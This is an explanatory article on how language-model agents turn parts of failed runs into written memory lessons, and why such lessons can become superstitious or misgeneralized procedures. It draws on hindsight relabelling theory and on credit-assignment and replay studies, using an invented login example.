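# Lessons from parts of failed agent runs and the risk of superstitious procedures

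## How agents turn past runs into written lessons

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to carry out tasks on websites, in code repositories or in business software. The model only produces text, and other software runs parts of that text as commands and returns the results. Many agents also keep a memory. When a task ends, a language model writes notes on what to do next time, and those notes are included at the start of later tasks. Some recent systems take notes even from failed attempts, because parts of them may have gone well. A step that came just before a good part can end up in the notes whether or not it helped. Psychologists call this kind of learning superstitious. A good deal of older research bears on how prone agent memory is to it and how an operator could tell.

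*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop at the centre of such an agent. A user gives an instruction in ordinary language. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, and the model responds with an action, such as a click, that changes the state of the environment. The loop repeats until the model issues a stop action or the agent reaches a step limit. A run, or episode, is one attempt at one task. Its trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions, along with any reasoning the model wrote during the run.

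An outcome label marks the whole run as a success or a failure. On a benchmark, a program can compare the final state with a known right answer. In ordinary use, no such answer is available, so designers often ask a language model to read the trajectory and judge whether the run succeeded.

### The memory cycle

A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* that an agent struggling with a login procedure today will struggle with it tomorrow unless somebody changes its prompt. Memory systems make such prompt changes automatically.

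*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the full cycle for agents that browse the web and fix software. After each run, the same language model that drove the agent reads the user's request, the trajectory and the final page, and labels the run a "success" or "failure" without seeing a correct answer. Another call to that model, the memory writer, reads the trajectory and produces at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. The system adds them to its store and deletes nothing. For each new task, the system converts the task's wording into a list of numbers (an embedding) and finds the past task with the most similar numbers. By default, it retrieves only the lessons from that one run. It adds them to the agent's standing instructions, with a request to discuss at each step whether to use each lesson.

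Because web pages are long, Ouyang and colleagues use the agent's own written thinking in place of the page contents in the trajectory. The memory writer therefore works partly from the agent's account of what happened, which affects how much a lesson can be worth. If the agent wrote "clearing the cache fixed it", the memory writer receives that claim as part of the record.

Other systems vary the steps. The one in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) does no retrieval. In its main experiment, it worked through tasks in blocks of twenty, rewrote its list of lessons after each block, and gave the agent the whole list for every task in the next block.

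All of this is in-context memory: stored text that enters the prompt and changes the agent's behaviour while the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay as they were. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the agent's choice of action as

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t)

The agent samples its next action a_t from a probability distribution that depends on the weights θ, the fixed instructions I, the current observation o_t and the retrieved memory m_t. Training changes θ, whereas in-context memory changes only m_t.

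Written lessons have some practical advantages over reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights in response to rewards. Fang and colleagues object that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and gives little insight into why a decision improved the result. A written lesson takes effect on the next task, and a person can read or delete it. But training usually spreads its adjustments over many runs, so a coincidence in one run tends to be outweighed by runs where it did not occur. A memory writer working from a single trajectory has no other runs to compare it with, so it can turn a lucky sequence into a standing instruction.

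### Which runs may teach

Designers have to decide which trajectories reach the memory writer. Wang and colleagues use a judging model to label each trajectory a success or a failure, and pass on only the successes. The memory writer turns these into workflows, each of which describes a goal and the steps that reach it. It is prompted to write workflows for pieces smaller than the whole task and to leave out the particulars. For example, a run in which the agent bought cat food and had it delivered yields a routine for searching for a product, with a blank for the product's name. Even this cautious design therefore stores parts of runs, though only of runs that the model judged successful as a whole.

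Ouyang and colleagues write up to three lessons per run, with different instructions for successful and failed runs. After a failure, the memory writer must first think about why the run failed and then state lessons or strategies for preventing a repeat. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, compared the instruction in their paper with the one in the released code, and found that the code version requires "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". Unlike a warning about what to avoid, a recovery procedure gives the agent a step to perform, and the memory writer has to find that step in a run that failed.

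Newer systems also look for successes inside failed runs. Lenovo's agent, described in *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), extracts "skill snippets" from every trajectory, regardless of how the task ended. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* likewise allows up to two success lessons and two failure lessons from each run, whatever its overall result. The developer writes a paragraph defining a local success, and in the main experiment any valid response from a tool counted, regardless of its content. That definition suited the test environment, which returned a valid response only when the agent had called a correct tool with correct parameters, but a live service may also return valid responses to incorrect calls.

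Fang and colleagues, at IBM, split trajectories into subtasks such as authentication and data retrieval, then write two to four tips for each. They also collect "recovery tips" from sequences in which something failed and then worked. One sample tip is to look up the password again when a login fails with "invalid credentials". This seems sensible, since a wrong password does cause that error. But the method relies on a language model to distinguish such fixes from cases in which the second attempt would have worked without the change.

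Designers want to learn from failed runs because successes are rare in hard or unfamiliar environments, and each attempt may take up somebody's time. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a simulated grid of rooms that had to pick up a grey key and never managed it. Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes a critique of its own attempt, produced generic advice about moving efficiently and executing the pick-up action correctly. The success-only rule of Wang and colleagues stored an empty workflow. The agent had seen a grey star during the run, and Hu and colleagues' method wrote directions to the star for any later task that might need them.

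The other reason is that failed runs contain competent work. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a data analysis that reaches wrong conclusions but has useful intermediate steps. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, and a single error spoils the result. Only about 35% of runs succeed, but the failed runs contain about 8.5 correct steps each on average. A memory that keeps only successful runs discards all of those steps.

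A single label for a whole run does not show which step was wrong. Fang and colleagues note that a failure that appears at step 15 may go back to a decision at step 3. Judging fragments of a run separately could help locate the error, but it weakens the evidence. A successful run at least shows that its whole sequence of actions was enough on one occasion. A fragment of a failed run shows only that the agent reached some intermediate result, and that result may have caused the later failure, as when an agent logs in to the wrong account. Reaching the result also does not show which of the earlier steps produced it.

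In *Remember Me, Refine Me*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that storing lessons from all new runs often worked less well than storing lessons from successful runs alone. They suspect that a single failed run gives too little context and so leads to "misguided experiences". When they first build the memory, they sample eight runs of each task so that the memory writer can compare successful attempts with failed ones, but an agent in service normally gets only one attempt at a task.

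### An invented example

In an invented example, an agent has to deploy a web service. It tries to log in to the hosting platform and fails. It clears the cache, tries again and gets in. It then uploads the code and starts the deployment, which fails because the agent chose the wrong region in the settings. The outcome label is "failure", but the memory writer looks for parts that went well, finds the login, and stores the lesson "clear the cache before logging in". But a login on this platform works on 70% of tries, regardless of earlier tries or the state of the cache.

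The agent got in because it tried again, and clearing the cache had no effect. The stored lesson includes clearing the cache but omits the retry. Nothing in the trajectory contradicts that lesson, because the agent failed, cleared the cache and then succeeded. Any agent that reacts to a failed login this way will produce the same sequence in 21% of its runs (a 30% chance of failing, then a 70% chance of succeeding). In 70% of the runs where the first login fails, clearing the cache will seem to have worked.

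Under the success-only rule, the memory would have stayed empty, but only because the region setting was wrong. With the right region, the run would have passed the judge, and the cache step could have entered the memory as part of a workflow. The failure instruction of Ouyang and colleagues would probably produce a lesson about checking the region. It allows two more lessons, and the cache step is an obvious candidate for a writer looking for recovery procedures.

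Once the lesson is in memory, later runs appear to support it. Agents now clear the cache every time, and seven logins in ten work on the first try. Because no agent logs in without clearing the cache, there are no runs to compare against that could show the lesson is wrong. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) distinguishes persistence from feedback. Persistence means that an error in memory stays available for every later task, whereas an error in ordinary reasoning disappears when the response ends. Feedback occurs because the agent's actions produce the next trajectory and so shape the evidence for repeating those actions.

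### Three kinds of bad lesson

The cache lesson is a superstitious procedure: the agent follows it because it once preceded a good result, although it did not help to cause that result. The measure that matters is the contingency, the difference between the chance of a result with the action and the chance without it:

contingency = P(login works | cache cleared) − P(login works | cache not cleared)

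Here it is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, on the platform where the agent learned the lesson as much as anywhere else.

A misgeneralized procedure works under the conditions where the agent learned it, but the agent applies it outside them. In another version of the invented example, the original platform kept expired login data in its cache, and clearing the cache raised the chance of getting in from 70% to 95%, a contingency of 0.25. If the agent carries the habit to a platform that keeps no such data, the contingency drops to zero. The sentence in memory is identical in both versions, so nobody can tell a superstitious lesson from a misgeneralized one by reading it.

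Conditions in the same place can also change over time. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without visible signs and still looks relevant to the task, so a system that retrieves by similarity will keep supplying it.

A plainly false lesson misstates what happened or how the environment works. An example would be "The deployment failed because the login timed out", since the trajectory shows a region error and a working login. A careful reader can catch this mistake from the trajectory alone. The same check would not catch the cache lesson, because the events in the trajectory happened in the order that lesson implies.

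Some real lessons are hard to classify as either superstition or misgeneralization. Nakayashiki gave models the trajectory of a run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance, had them write a lesson, and asked a fresh session of the same model which tool to use next. In three printed examples where the lesson influenced the choice, the lesson was to switch tools after an error, but the new session switched before any error had occurred. The first session may have turned bad luck into advice against a sound tool, which is close to superstition, or the advice may have been reasonable as a fallback and the new session misgeneralized it. Nakayashiki did not measure how often each happened.

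A false connection can also come from a shared cause rather than luck. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives an example from simulated housework. When the task is to heat something, the system retrieves old trajectories that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. An agent may come to treat the mention as the reason to go, although the type of task explains both. In the login story, the equivalent would be an agent that clears the cache mostly at night, when the platform is quiet and logins work more often. Clearing the cache would then correlate with success over hundreds of runs without contributing to it, so more records would not expose the false connection.

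The three kinds call for different repairs. For example, the prompt for memory writers in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) requires each lesson to state when it applies and when it does not, which guards directly against misgeneralization. For successful runs, it also requires the writer to support each key decision with what happened next in the trajectory, as a sign that the choice "was necessary for success". This makes it easier to catch a lesson that misreports the run. For the cache lesson, though, the writer could truthfully report that the agent cleared the cache and the next login worked. Clearing the cache was necessary only if the login would have failed without it, and the trajectory has no record of that.

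## Relabelling failed attempts as successes: what the proofs show

Reinforcement-learning researchers were training agents on failed runs years before language-model agents had written memories. Their setting is simpler than a written memory because the lessons are numbers, the goals are exact, and the agent can practise many thousands of times. Researchers have therefore been able to prove when learning from failures gives the right answer and when it rewards luck.

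Hindsight relabelling treats a run that missed its goal as a successful demonstration of the goal it did reach. The best-known method comes from OpenAI's *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which explains the idea with a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns only that these movements do not score. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the record of the miss also shows how to hit a different spot.

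### How hindsight experience replay works

The method addresses sparse rewards, meaning feedback that arrives only when the agent reaches its goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle in which the agent sees a row of n zeros and ones, flips one at each step, and has to match a target row. It receives −1 at every step until the rows match. With more than about 40 digits, an agent that starts out flipping at random will practically never hit the target, so every step earns the same −1 and the agent has nothing to learn from.

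The agent in this method keeps an estimate Q(s, a, g) for each combination of a state s, an action a and a goal g. Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues g as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Because the goal is part of the estimate, the agent can hold one opinion of an action as a route to one place and another opinion of it as a route elsewhere. Learning then goes as follows:

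1. The agent receives a goal g, attempts it, and records each step as a state, an action and the next state.
2. The algorithm stores each step with the original goal g and the reward the agent earned.
3. It stores the same step again with a new goal g′, a state that the run actually reached later on, and works out what the reward would have been under g′.
4. It draws stored steps at random and uses each one to adjust Q.

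For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, the adjustment is

Q(s, a, g′) ← Q(s, a, g′) + η [ R(s, g′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g′) − Q(s, a, g′) ]

R(s, g′) is 1 if state s fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise, a slightly different scale from the −1 in the puzzle. The next state is s′, and the "max" picks the best action available there. The discount γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on this step, and the learning rate η sets how much of that gap each update closes. Since η is small, any single record moves the estimate only slightly.

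Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that swapping the goal is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them. For example, a puck hit at a certain angle travels the same way whatever the player was aiming at.

In the puzzle, their agent handled up to 13 digits without relabelling and 50 with it. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The arm's only feedback was whether the object was at the target. The learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it, although sliding required drawing several new goals per step from later in the same run. The team also moved the lifting behaviour to a physical arm, which succeeded in 2 of 5 trials because it could not tolerate small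 errors in locating the box. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

### When relabelling gives the right values

Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved two theorems about bias in this method in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. Bias here means that the estimates are wrong on average and would stay wrong with unlimited data.

One theorem supports the method in deterministic environments, where the state and the action fully determine the next state. It assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other and has some chance of trying every action during practice. Under those conditions, the relabelled updates move Q towards its true values on average. If the number of states is finite, the true values are also the only fixed point of the updates.

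A fair estimate of an action has to weight each possible next state by its real probability. Relabelling picks the goal after the fact, from whatever followed the next state, so next states that led to a given goal are over-represented among the records that carry that goal. This can't happen in a deterministic environment, where an action taken in a given state has only one possible next state. There, relabelling changes how often the algorithm practises each combination of state, action and goal, but not what it learns from each one. The other two assumptions ensure that it practises every combination.

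### Why chancy actions look too good

The other theorem is a counterexample. Blier and Ollivier take any environment with finitely many states and add one action that sends the agent from wherever it is to a random state, each equally likely, and freezes it there permanently. They prove that hindsight experience replay overvalues this action as a route to every goal, from every state in which the agent can still move.

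An example with 100 states shows how large the error can be. The jump lands on any particular goal 1% of the time. But whenever the algorithm relabels a jump, the new goal is the place where the agent landed, because the agent never leaves it. Every relabelled jump is thus a perfect success. Suppose the algorithm relabels four records in five, a common setting, and that goals and attempts are spread evenly. Among records of jumps filed under a given goal, the share that reached it is

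0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 1% = 80.2%

The agent will treat a gamble with a 1% chance of success as if it had an 80% chance. More practice does not correct this, because new jumps add records in the same proportions.

The inventors foresaw this problem. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) described an action that moves the agent to a random state and ends the run, and remarked that it would seem perfect in hindsight. They said they had not noticed the problem in practice. The theorem for deterministic environments may explain why, because simulated robot arms respond to the same command in the same way.

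Blier and Ollivier also tested how much randomness hindsight experience replay can tolerate. Their agent moved around a four-dimensional space, with each dimension looping back on itself, and the environment added a small random shift to every move. The method learned this task faster than the unbiased methods they tested. When they added the jump-and-freeze action, whose result was almost pure luck and could not be undone, hindsight experience replay failed to learn, while the unbiased methods succeeded.

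### Luck mistaken for skill

A related family of methods, including the well-known Decision Transformer, copies what worked instead of estimating value. The algorithm records what each past run achieved and trains the agent to predict which action preceded that result. The user then asks for a high score, and the agent does what agents did in the runs that ended with one. A memory writer that turns successful stretches of a run into instructions works in much the same way.

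Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the flaw with a game that offers three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these pays 1 about half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The training data contain each action equally often. Among the runs that ended with a payment of 1, two thirds chose the safe action and one third took this gamble. An agent trained to copy those runs gambles a third of the time, and its average result is

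2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The target was 1, and the agent could have reached it every time. The runs in which the same gamble lost money are labelled with a different result, so the agent never uses them when the target is a win.

Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of copying reliably achieves a result only if knowing the result gives no information about how random events in the environment turned out. A payment of 1 does not meet this condition, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the copying agent won about 60% of games. Its win rate was the same whether it trained on 5% of the data or all five million steps.

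Their remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups by what the agent did and gives every run in a group the group's average result. A second network tries to predict the environment's responses from the group labels. If the labels improve its predictions, the groups partly reflect luck, and training penalises the sorting. A lucky gamble then gets the same score as an unlucky one. ESPER chose the safe action in the three-action game and won about 80% of its games of 2048.

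Proofs only partly settle how well such methods work when outcomes depend on luck. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) studied several of these methods, including some that relabel goals, and proved that behaviour stays close to the best possible when the environment is sufficiently close to deterministic. They also found environments outside that range where a tiny change in the probabilities makes the agent's success rate jump. Their analysis assumes unlimited data. The proof of near-best behaviour does not cover a login that works 70% of the time, because such a login is far from deterministic.

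### Corrections

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, made an early attempt to correct the bias in hindsight experience replay. They attributed the bias to the fact that an agent given the new goal from the start might never have taken the recorded actions. To correct for this, they gave relabelled steps larger rewards than real ones, for instance by halving the penalty for each relabelled step that had not yet reached its goal. This sped up learning on two simulated arm tasks, though in some experiments the unmodified method later caught up.

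This does not correct the bias from luck. Both tasks ran in a physics simulator with little randomness, so the plain method had little or no such bias to remove, and the gain probably came from something else. If an action succeeded by chance, a larger reward for the relabelled success would make the method overvalue that action even more.

*USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as survivorship bias. If a random event can stop a robot from reaching a place, hindsight experience replay will choose that place as the new goal only for runs in which the event did not happen. In the paper's first example, a robot on a small map can take a long, safe route or a short one through a square that disables it 75% of the time. Hindsight experience replay learned to take the short route.

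They derive the size of the distortion from Bayes' rule:

share of s′ in the records for goal g = true chance of s′ × (chance of g after s′ ÷ chance of g before the outcome is known)

A robot that gets through the risky square is four times as likely to reach the far side as one that has yet to try. Records filed under the far side therefore overrepresent lucky passages by a factor of four. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each record a weight that cancels the factor.

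Weights alone are not enough, because runs that broke down are never recorded under the goal of reaching the far side, so there is nothing to reweight. Schramm and colleagues therefore also draw some goals at random from the whole space, regardless of what the run achieved. A run that broke down on the risky square then sometimes counts as a failure to reach the far side.

With both changes, the agent took the safe route. In a driving task, it waited at a red light that the plain method had learned to run. A simulated robot throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the plain method. A physical robot navigating around obstacles succeeded in 6 out of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the plain method, but that is too few trials to say much. The method needs about 2.5 times as many network calculations per update, and its proof assumes that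 the agent can see everything that affects what happens next.

Blier and Ollivier's own solution works on a similar principle. Each time the agent visits a state, their algorithm raises the estimate for the goal achieved there and updates the estimate for a goal drawn independently of the run. The second update usually lowers the estimate a little, and once the estimates are correct, the decreases offset the increases on average. This method makes learning noisier, and the algorithm failed on the box-pushing task, which hindsight experience replay solves easily.

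### The login example

In the invented login example, 70% of password logins succeed whether or not the agent clears the cache first. Suppose the hosting platform also accepts a token, a stored key that replaces the password, and that 95% of token logins succeed. Agents try each method 100 times, once per run.

A memory that stores only relabelled successes files each run under the outcome it reached. Seventy cache runs and 95 token runs go under "how to log in". The other 35 runs go under "how to reach the error page", which an agent trying to log in won't check. The login file therefore shows both methods succeeding every time.

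| Method | True success rate | Rate among relabelled successes only | Rate with four relabelled copies per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache, then log in | 70% | 100% | 92% |
| Log in with the token | 95% | 100% | 99% |

The last column shows the counts under hindsight experience replay, which also keeps each attempt under its original goal. The cache method would have 70 original successes, 280 relabelled copies and 30 original failures, for a success rate of 350 out of 380. Both methods' rates are too high, but the token method still has the higher one because the failures are kept under the goal they missed.

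Even this can lead to a wrong choice when the better option has a drawback. Suppose a third method always works but is slow, and the discount for delay lowers its value to 0.90. It is still better than the cache method, whose true value is 0.70. With relabelled data, however, the cache method scores 0.92 and ranks first, much as the robot preferred the short route through the risky square.

The success-only memory also doesn't show each method's true contingency, which is its success rate minus that of an ordinary login. The true contingency is 0 for clearing the cache and 0.25 for using the token. In the memory, both methods and the ordinary login have succeeded 100% of the time, so both contingencies come out as 100% − 100% = 0, and an operator could not tell the useless step from the useful one.

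The number of records carries some information about how well a method works, but it also depends on how often agents tried it. If agents cleared the cache 1,000 times and used the token 100 times, the login file holds 700 cache records and 95 token records. An agent that copies them in proportion will clear the cache in 88% of its runs and log in 73% of the time. If large groups of agents repeat this cycle, the ratio of token records to cache records grows by a factor of 95/70 per round, and token records become the majority in the eighth. Plain copying of successes can therefore recover from a bad start if the counts are kept, but a list of written lessons has only one line for each method and no counts.

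### What carries over to written lessons

The selection effect applies fully to language agents, because it depends on which records a system keeps, not on whether it stores them as numbers or sentences. Systems such as ECHO (Hu and colleagues) and AgentHER apply relabelling to these agents, and any memory writer that looks for local successes in failed runs makes a similar selection. The distinction between deterministic and stochastic environments is also useful, because directions to a file or the format a program requires will normally work again if they worked once, while logins, searches on a live site and calls to a busy server may not.

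The guarantee for deterministic environments assumes an agent that repeatedly tries every action in every state, so it does not carry over to a memory writer that has seen only one run, even if the environment is deterministic. Suppose logins always work, with or without clearing the cache. A learning algorithm would at some point try logging in directly and find that this takes one step fewer. With the discount of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, the direct route is worth about 2% more, which is enough for a well-trained agent to drop the extra step. For the memory writer, determinism rules out luck as an explanation for the success but does not show that every step was needed. With no record of the shorter route, the memory writer includes clearing the cache in the lesson.

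Both theorems describe averages over many samples. A numerical estimate starts to fall when failures under the same goal come in, but a written lesson such as "Clear the cache before logging in" has no success rate attached and stays the same until something rewrites or deletes it. For a lesson from a single run, the error from having so little data may well be larger than the bias that Blier and Ollivier describe.

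Written lessons also tend to lose the relabelled goal. In hindsight experience replay, every relabelled record includes its new goal, so a route to the wrong place counts only as a route to that place. Hu and colleagues keep this link when they store directions to the grey star as directions to the star. Other systems link lessons to goals less strictly. The one Ouyang and colleagues built retrieves lessons by the wording of the task that produced them, so a lesson about logging in, drawn from a failed deployment, is stored under the deployment request. If the lesson omits the result the steps led to, a later agent may read the steps as advice on how to deploy. That would be a misgeneralized procedure even if the steps were a sound way to log in.

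Written lessons have two advantages over a table of values. A lesson can include its goal, its conditions and the number of times it has worked and failed, and the model that reads it can apply general knowledge, which may lead it to discount a link between a cache and a password. Neither advantage supplies the missing failures. To include those, the operator has to record each run's original goal and count the runs that missed it, as Schramm and colleagues do when they score a broken-down robot against its original goal of reaching the far side of the map. Even a correct success rate for "clear the cache, then log in" applies only to the whole sequence, and working out how much each step contributed takes a different kind of evidence.

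## Identifying the steps that mattered: theory and replay tests

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the task of working out how much each step contributed to a later result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that a single success can rest on a vast number of earlier decisions. They write that in most real tasks, feedback arrives late and gives little sign of which actions caused it, so an agent has trouble telling luck from good decisions.

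There are 1,024 ways to divide a run of ten steps into those that mattered and those that did not, and the label "success" is compatible with all of them. Training methods therefore need a rule for dividing credit among the steps. GRPO, a widely used method for training language agents, compares several runs of the same task and gives every step in a run the same credit. Other methods give more credit to steps closer to the reward. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) object in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that closeness in time is only a rule of thumb for cause and effect. In the invented login example, this rule favours clearing the cache, a useless step that the agent took immediately before it logged in.

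### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the advantage of an action, which is how much better the agent does by taking it than by behaving as usual:

A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x)

Here x is the situation, a is the action, and the return is the total reward that follows. Q(x, a) is the average return when the agent takes a and then acts as usual. V(x) is the average return when the agent also chooses its first action as usual. (In hindsight experience replay, Q was instead the average return when the agent takes a and then acts in the best possible way.)

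An ordinary estimate of Q uses only runs in which the agent took the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues look at the matter from the other end and ask how likely it is, given the result, that the agent had taken a. They write π(a|x) for the probability that the agent takes a in situation x, and h(a|x, z) for the same probability among runs that ended with return z. They then prove that

A(x, a) = E[ (1 − π(a|x) / h(a|x, Z)) × Z ]

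where Z is the return of a run and E is the average over runs in which the agent takes a.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, by which π/h equals the overall chance of a return divided by its chance after action a. Averaging over runs that begin with a multiplies each return by its chance after a, which cancels the denominator and leaves the overall average return, V(x). The proof assumes that every return possible in that situation sometimes follows a, because a return that never follows a would drop out of the average.

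The factor 1 − π/h is the credit. It is positive if the action is more common among runs with that result than among runs in general, and negative if it is less common. If the two probabilities are equal, the credit is zero. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that the result then gives no new information about whether the agent took the action.

Suppose an agent whose first login has failed clears the cache before half of its retries, and 70% of retries work either way. A success earns 1 and a failure 0. In 100 retries, the agent gets in 35 times after clearing the cache and 35 times without clearing it. Half of the successful retries followed a cleared cache, so the credit is

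1 − 0.5 / 0.5 = 0

Suppose the agent uses a token for half of its retries and the password for the rest, and the token succeeds 95% of the time and the password 70%. The token accounts for 47.5 of every 82.5 successes, so h is 0.576 and the credit is about 0.13. Multiplying the credit by the token's success rate gives an advantage of 0.125, which is half the token's contingency of 0.25. For a choice between two actions, the advantage of one always equals its contingency times the share of cases in which the agent takes the other.

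Once every agent follows a lesson, that share is zero, so even the token would have an advantage of zero.

The probabilities also have to be estimated. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses the practical difficulty of estimating their ratio, and a single run is far too little data to do it. If the only recorded retry followed a cleared cache and worked, the estimate of h is 100%, and the credit comes out as 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5 instead of zero.

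Even many runs can mislead when the step and the outcome share a cause, such as the time of day for the agent that clears the cache mostly at night. Suppose half of the retries happen at night, when 90% work, and half by day, when 50% work. If the agent clears the cache before 80% of its night retries and 20% of its day retries, it clears the cache before half of all retries but before 59% of the successful ones. The useless step then gets a credit of 0.15. Including the hour in the description of the situation would remove the error, but somebody has to know that the hour matters.

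Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that uses a later state in place of the return. This version suits fragments of failed runs, because a failed deployment has a return of zero even if the login went well. For the login, it compares how often the agent clears the cache in general with how often it did so in runs that reached the logged-in page. The general rate can't be calculated from a memory that stores only successes.

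### Correct, necessary and helpful steps

People who call a step "useful" may mean that it was correct, necessary or helpful. A step is correct if it is a valid action that does what the agent intended. It is necessary if this particular run would have failed without it. It is helpful if it made success more likely than the available alternatives would have. The login example, with a few variations, shows that a step can meet one of these definitions but not another.

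| Step | Correct | Necessary in this run | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the cache before the retry | Yes | No | No |
| Trying the login again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using the token when the password would also have worked this time | Yes | No | Yes, 95% against 70% |
| Opening the first of two equally good browsers | Yes | Yes, if the agent would otherwise have opened none | No, compared with opening the second |

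A reader of the trajectory can often judge whether a step was correct, but whether it was necessary or helpful depends on what the agent would have done instead. In the browser example, deleting the step ends the run, while replacing it changes nothing.

A lesson for later runs should contain helpful steps. It should include the token, even though the password would have worked this time, but not the choice between the browsers.

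### Replaying a run with one action changed

Executed replay supplies the missing comparison. A researcher restores a run to the point before a step, has the agent take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. Because the researcher sets the action, it no longer depends on the time of day or anything else that might also affect the result. The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A text game can do this, but a live website usually cannot, and sending an email cannot be undone.

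The choice of comparison matters as much as the replay. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. The first and third steps are coin flips with no effect on the result. The second is also a coin flip, and the fourth copies its value correctly 90% of the time. The result is the average of the second and fourth values.

If a researcher changes the first step of a run that scored 1 and reruns the rest, the second step flips its coin again and the average score falls to 0.5. Changing the second step also lowers the average to 0.5. Judged by the drop from the original score, the first step, which did nothing, therefore looks as important as the second, which mattered most.

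Also replaying the original action solves the problem in this chain. Whichever way the first coin lands, the later average is 0.5, so the difference is zero. Fixing the second value at 1 gives an average of 0.95 and fixing it at 0 gives 0.05, a difference of 0.9. The same precaution applies to the login example, where the fair comparison for "clear the cache and retry" is "retry" alone, not the earlier failed login.

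Mahale's own remedy is to reuse the original run's random numbers in all later steps. Useless steps then show an effect of exactly zero, but so does the decisive second step in about one run in ten. In those runs, the fourth step copies the information wrongly, so the second step's direct contribution and its contribution through the fourth step cancel out. A zero from one run therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing. Resampling an action from the agent's usual behaviour also gives an effect of zero if the agent always makes the same choice, because the "new" action is the same as the old one. This would happen with an agent whose memory tells it to clear the cache, so the researcher has to force a different action.

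Even a sound replay may leave two steps that could be credited. Mahale compared the measure with an existing rule that selects the last step at which a change still affects the outcome. That rule selected the fourth step in all 60 trials, while Mahale's measure selected the second in 52 of them. The difference came from the second step, and the result became fixed at the fourth. Mahale considers both answers defensible, as long as whoever reports one says which question it answers.

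### How far replay agrees with itself

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested how reliable executed replay is in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it on a table. Zhang took four turns spread across each of 43 recorded runs, 172 in all. At each turn, the agent repeated its original action or took one of four alternatives, and then played on. Zhang measured the original action's effect as its success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives.

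Zhang played 16 continuations for each of 5 actions at each of 172 turns, then played a second set with fresh random numbers, for a total of 27,520 continuations. If replay measures the effect of a step well, the two sets should agree.

They agreed on one measure much more than on the other. The Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.736. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, was 0.330. Zhang also recalculated both with fewer continuations in the first set, keeping the second at 16:

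| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

More continuations made the estimated effects much more stable but improved the ranking only a little. This is probably because a few steps had large effects, which both sets detected, while most had effects near zero, so their order was largely due to chance. Only 3 of the 172 effects had an uncertainty interval that excluded zero, and the typical interval was 59 percentage points wide.

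Replay ranked steps better within single runs, which is the ranking a memory writer would need. The median Spearman correlation within runs was 0.600, although Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs because the others had too many ties. The pooled correlation of 0.330 also has a wide interval, from 0.134 to 0.517. The study therefore shows that even 32 continuations of every action, split between two sets, leave most individual steps unresolved, but not that replay ranks steps badly in general.

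Zhang then compared the replays with two ways of scoring steps that need less computation. In the first, a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, read the run and gave each step a score of −1, 0 or 1. Within runs, its scores had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the replay effects, which is weak but better than chance. The second adapts the hindsight idea of Harutyunyan and colleagues to language models by measuring the probability that the agent's model assigns to an action when given the outcome. Its median correlation was 0.019, indistinguishable from chance.

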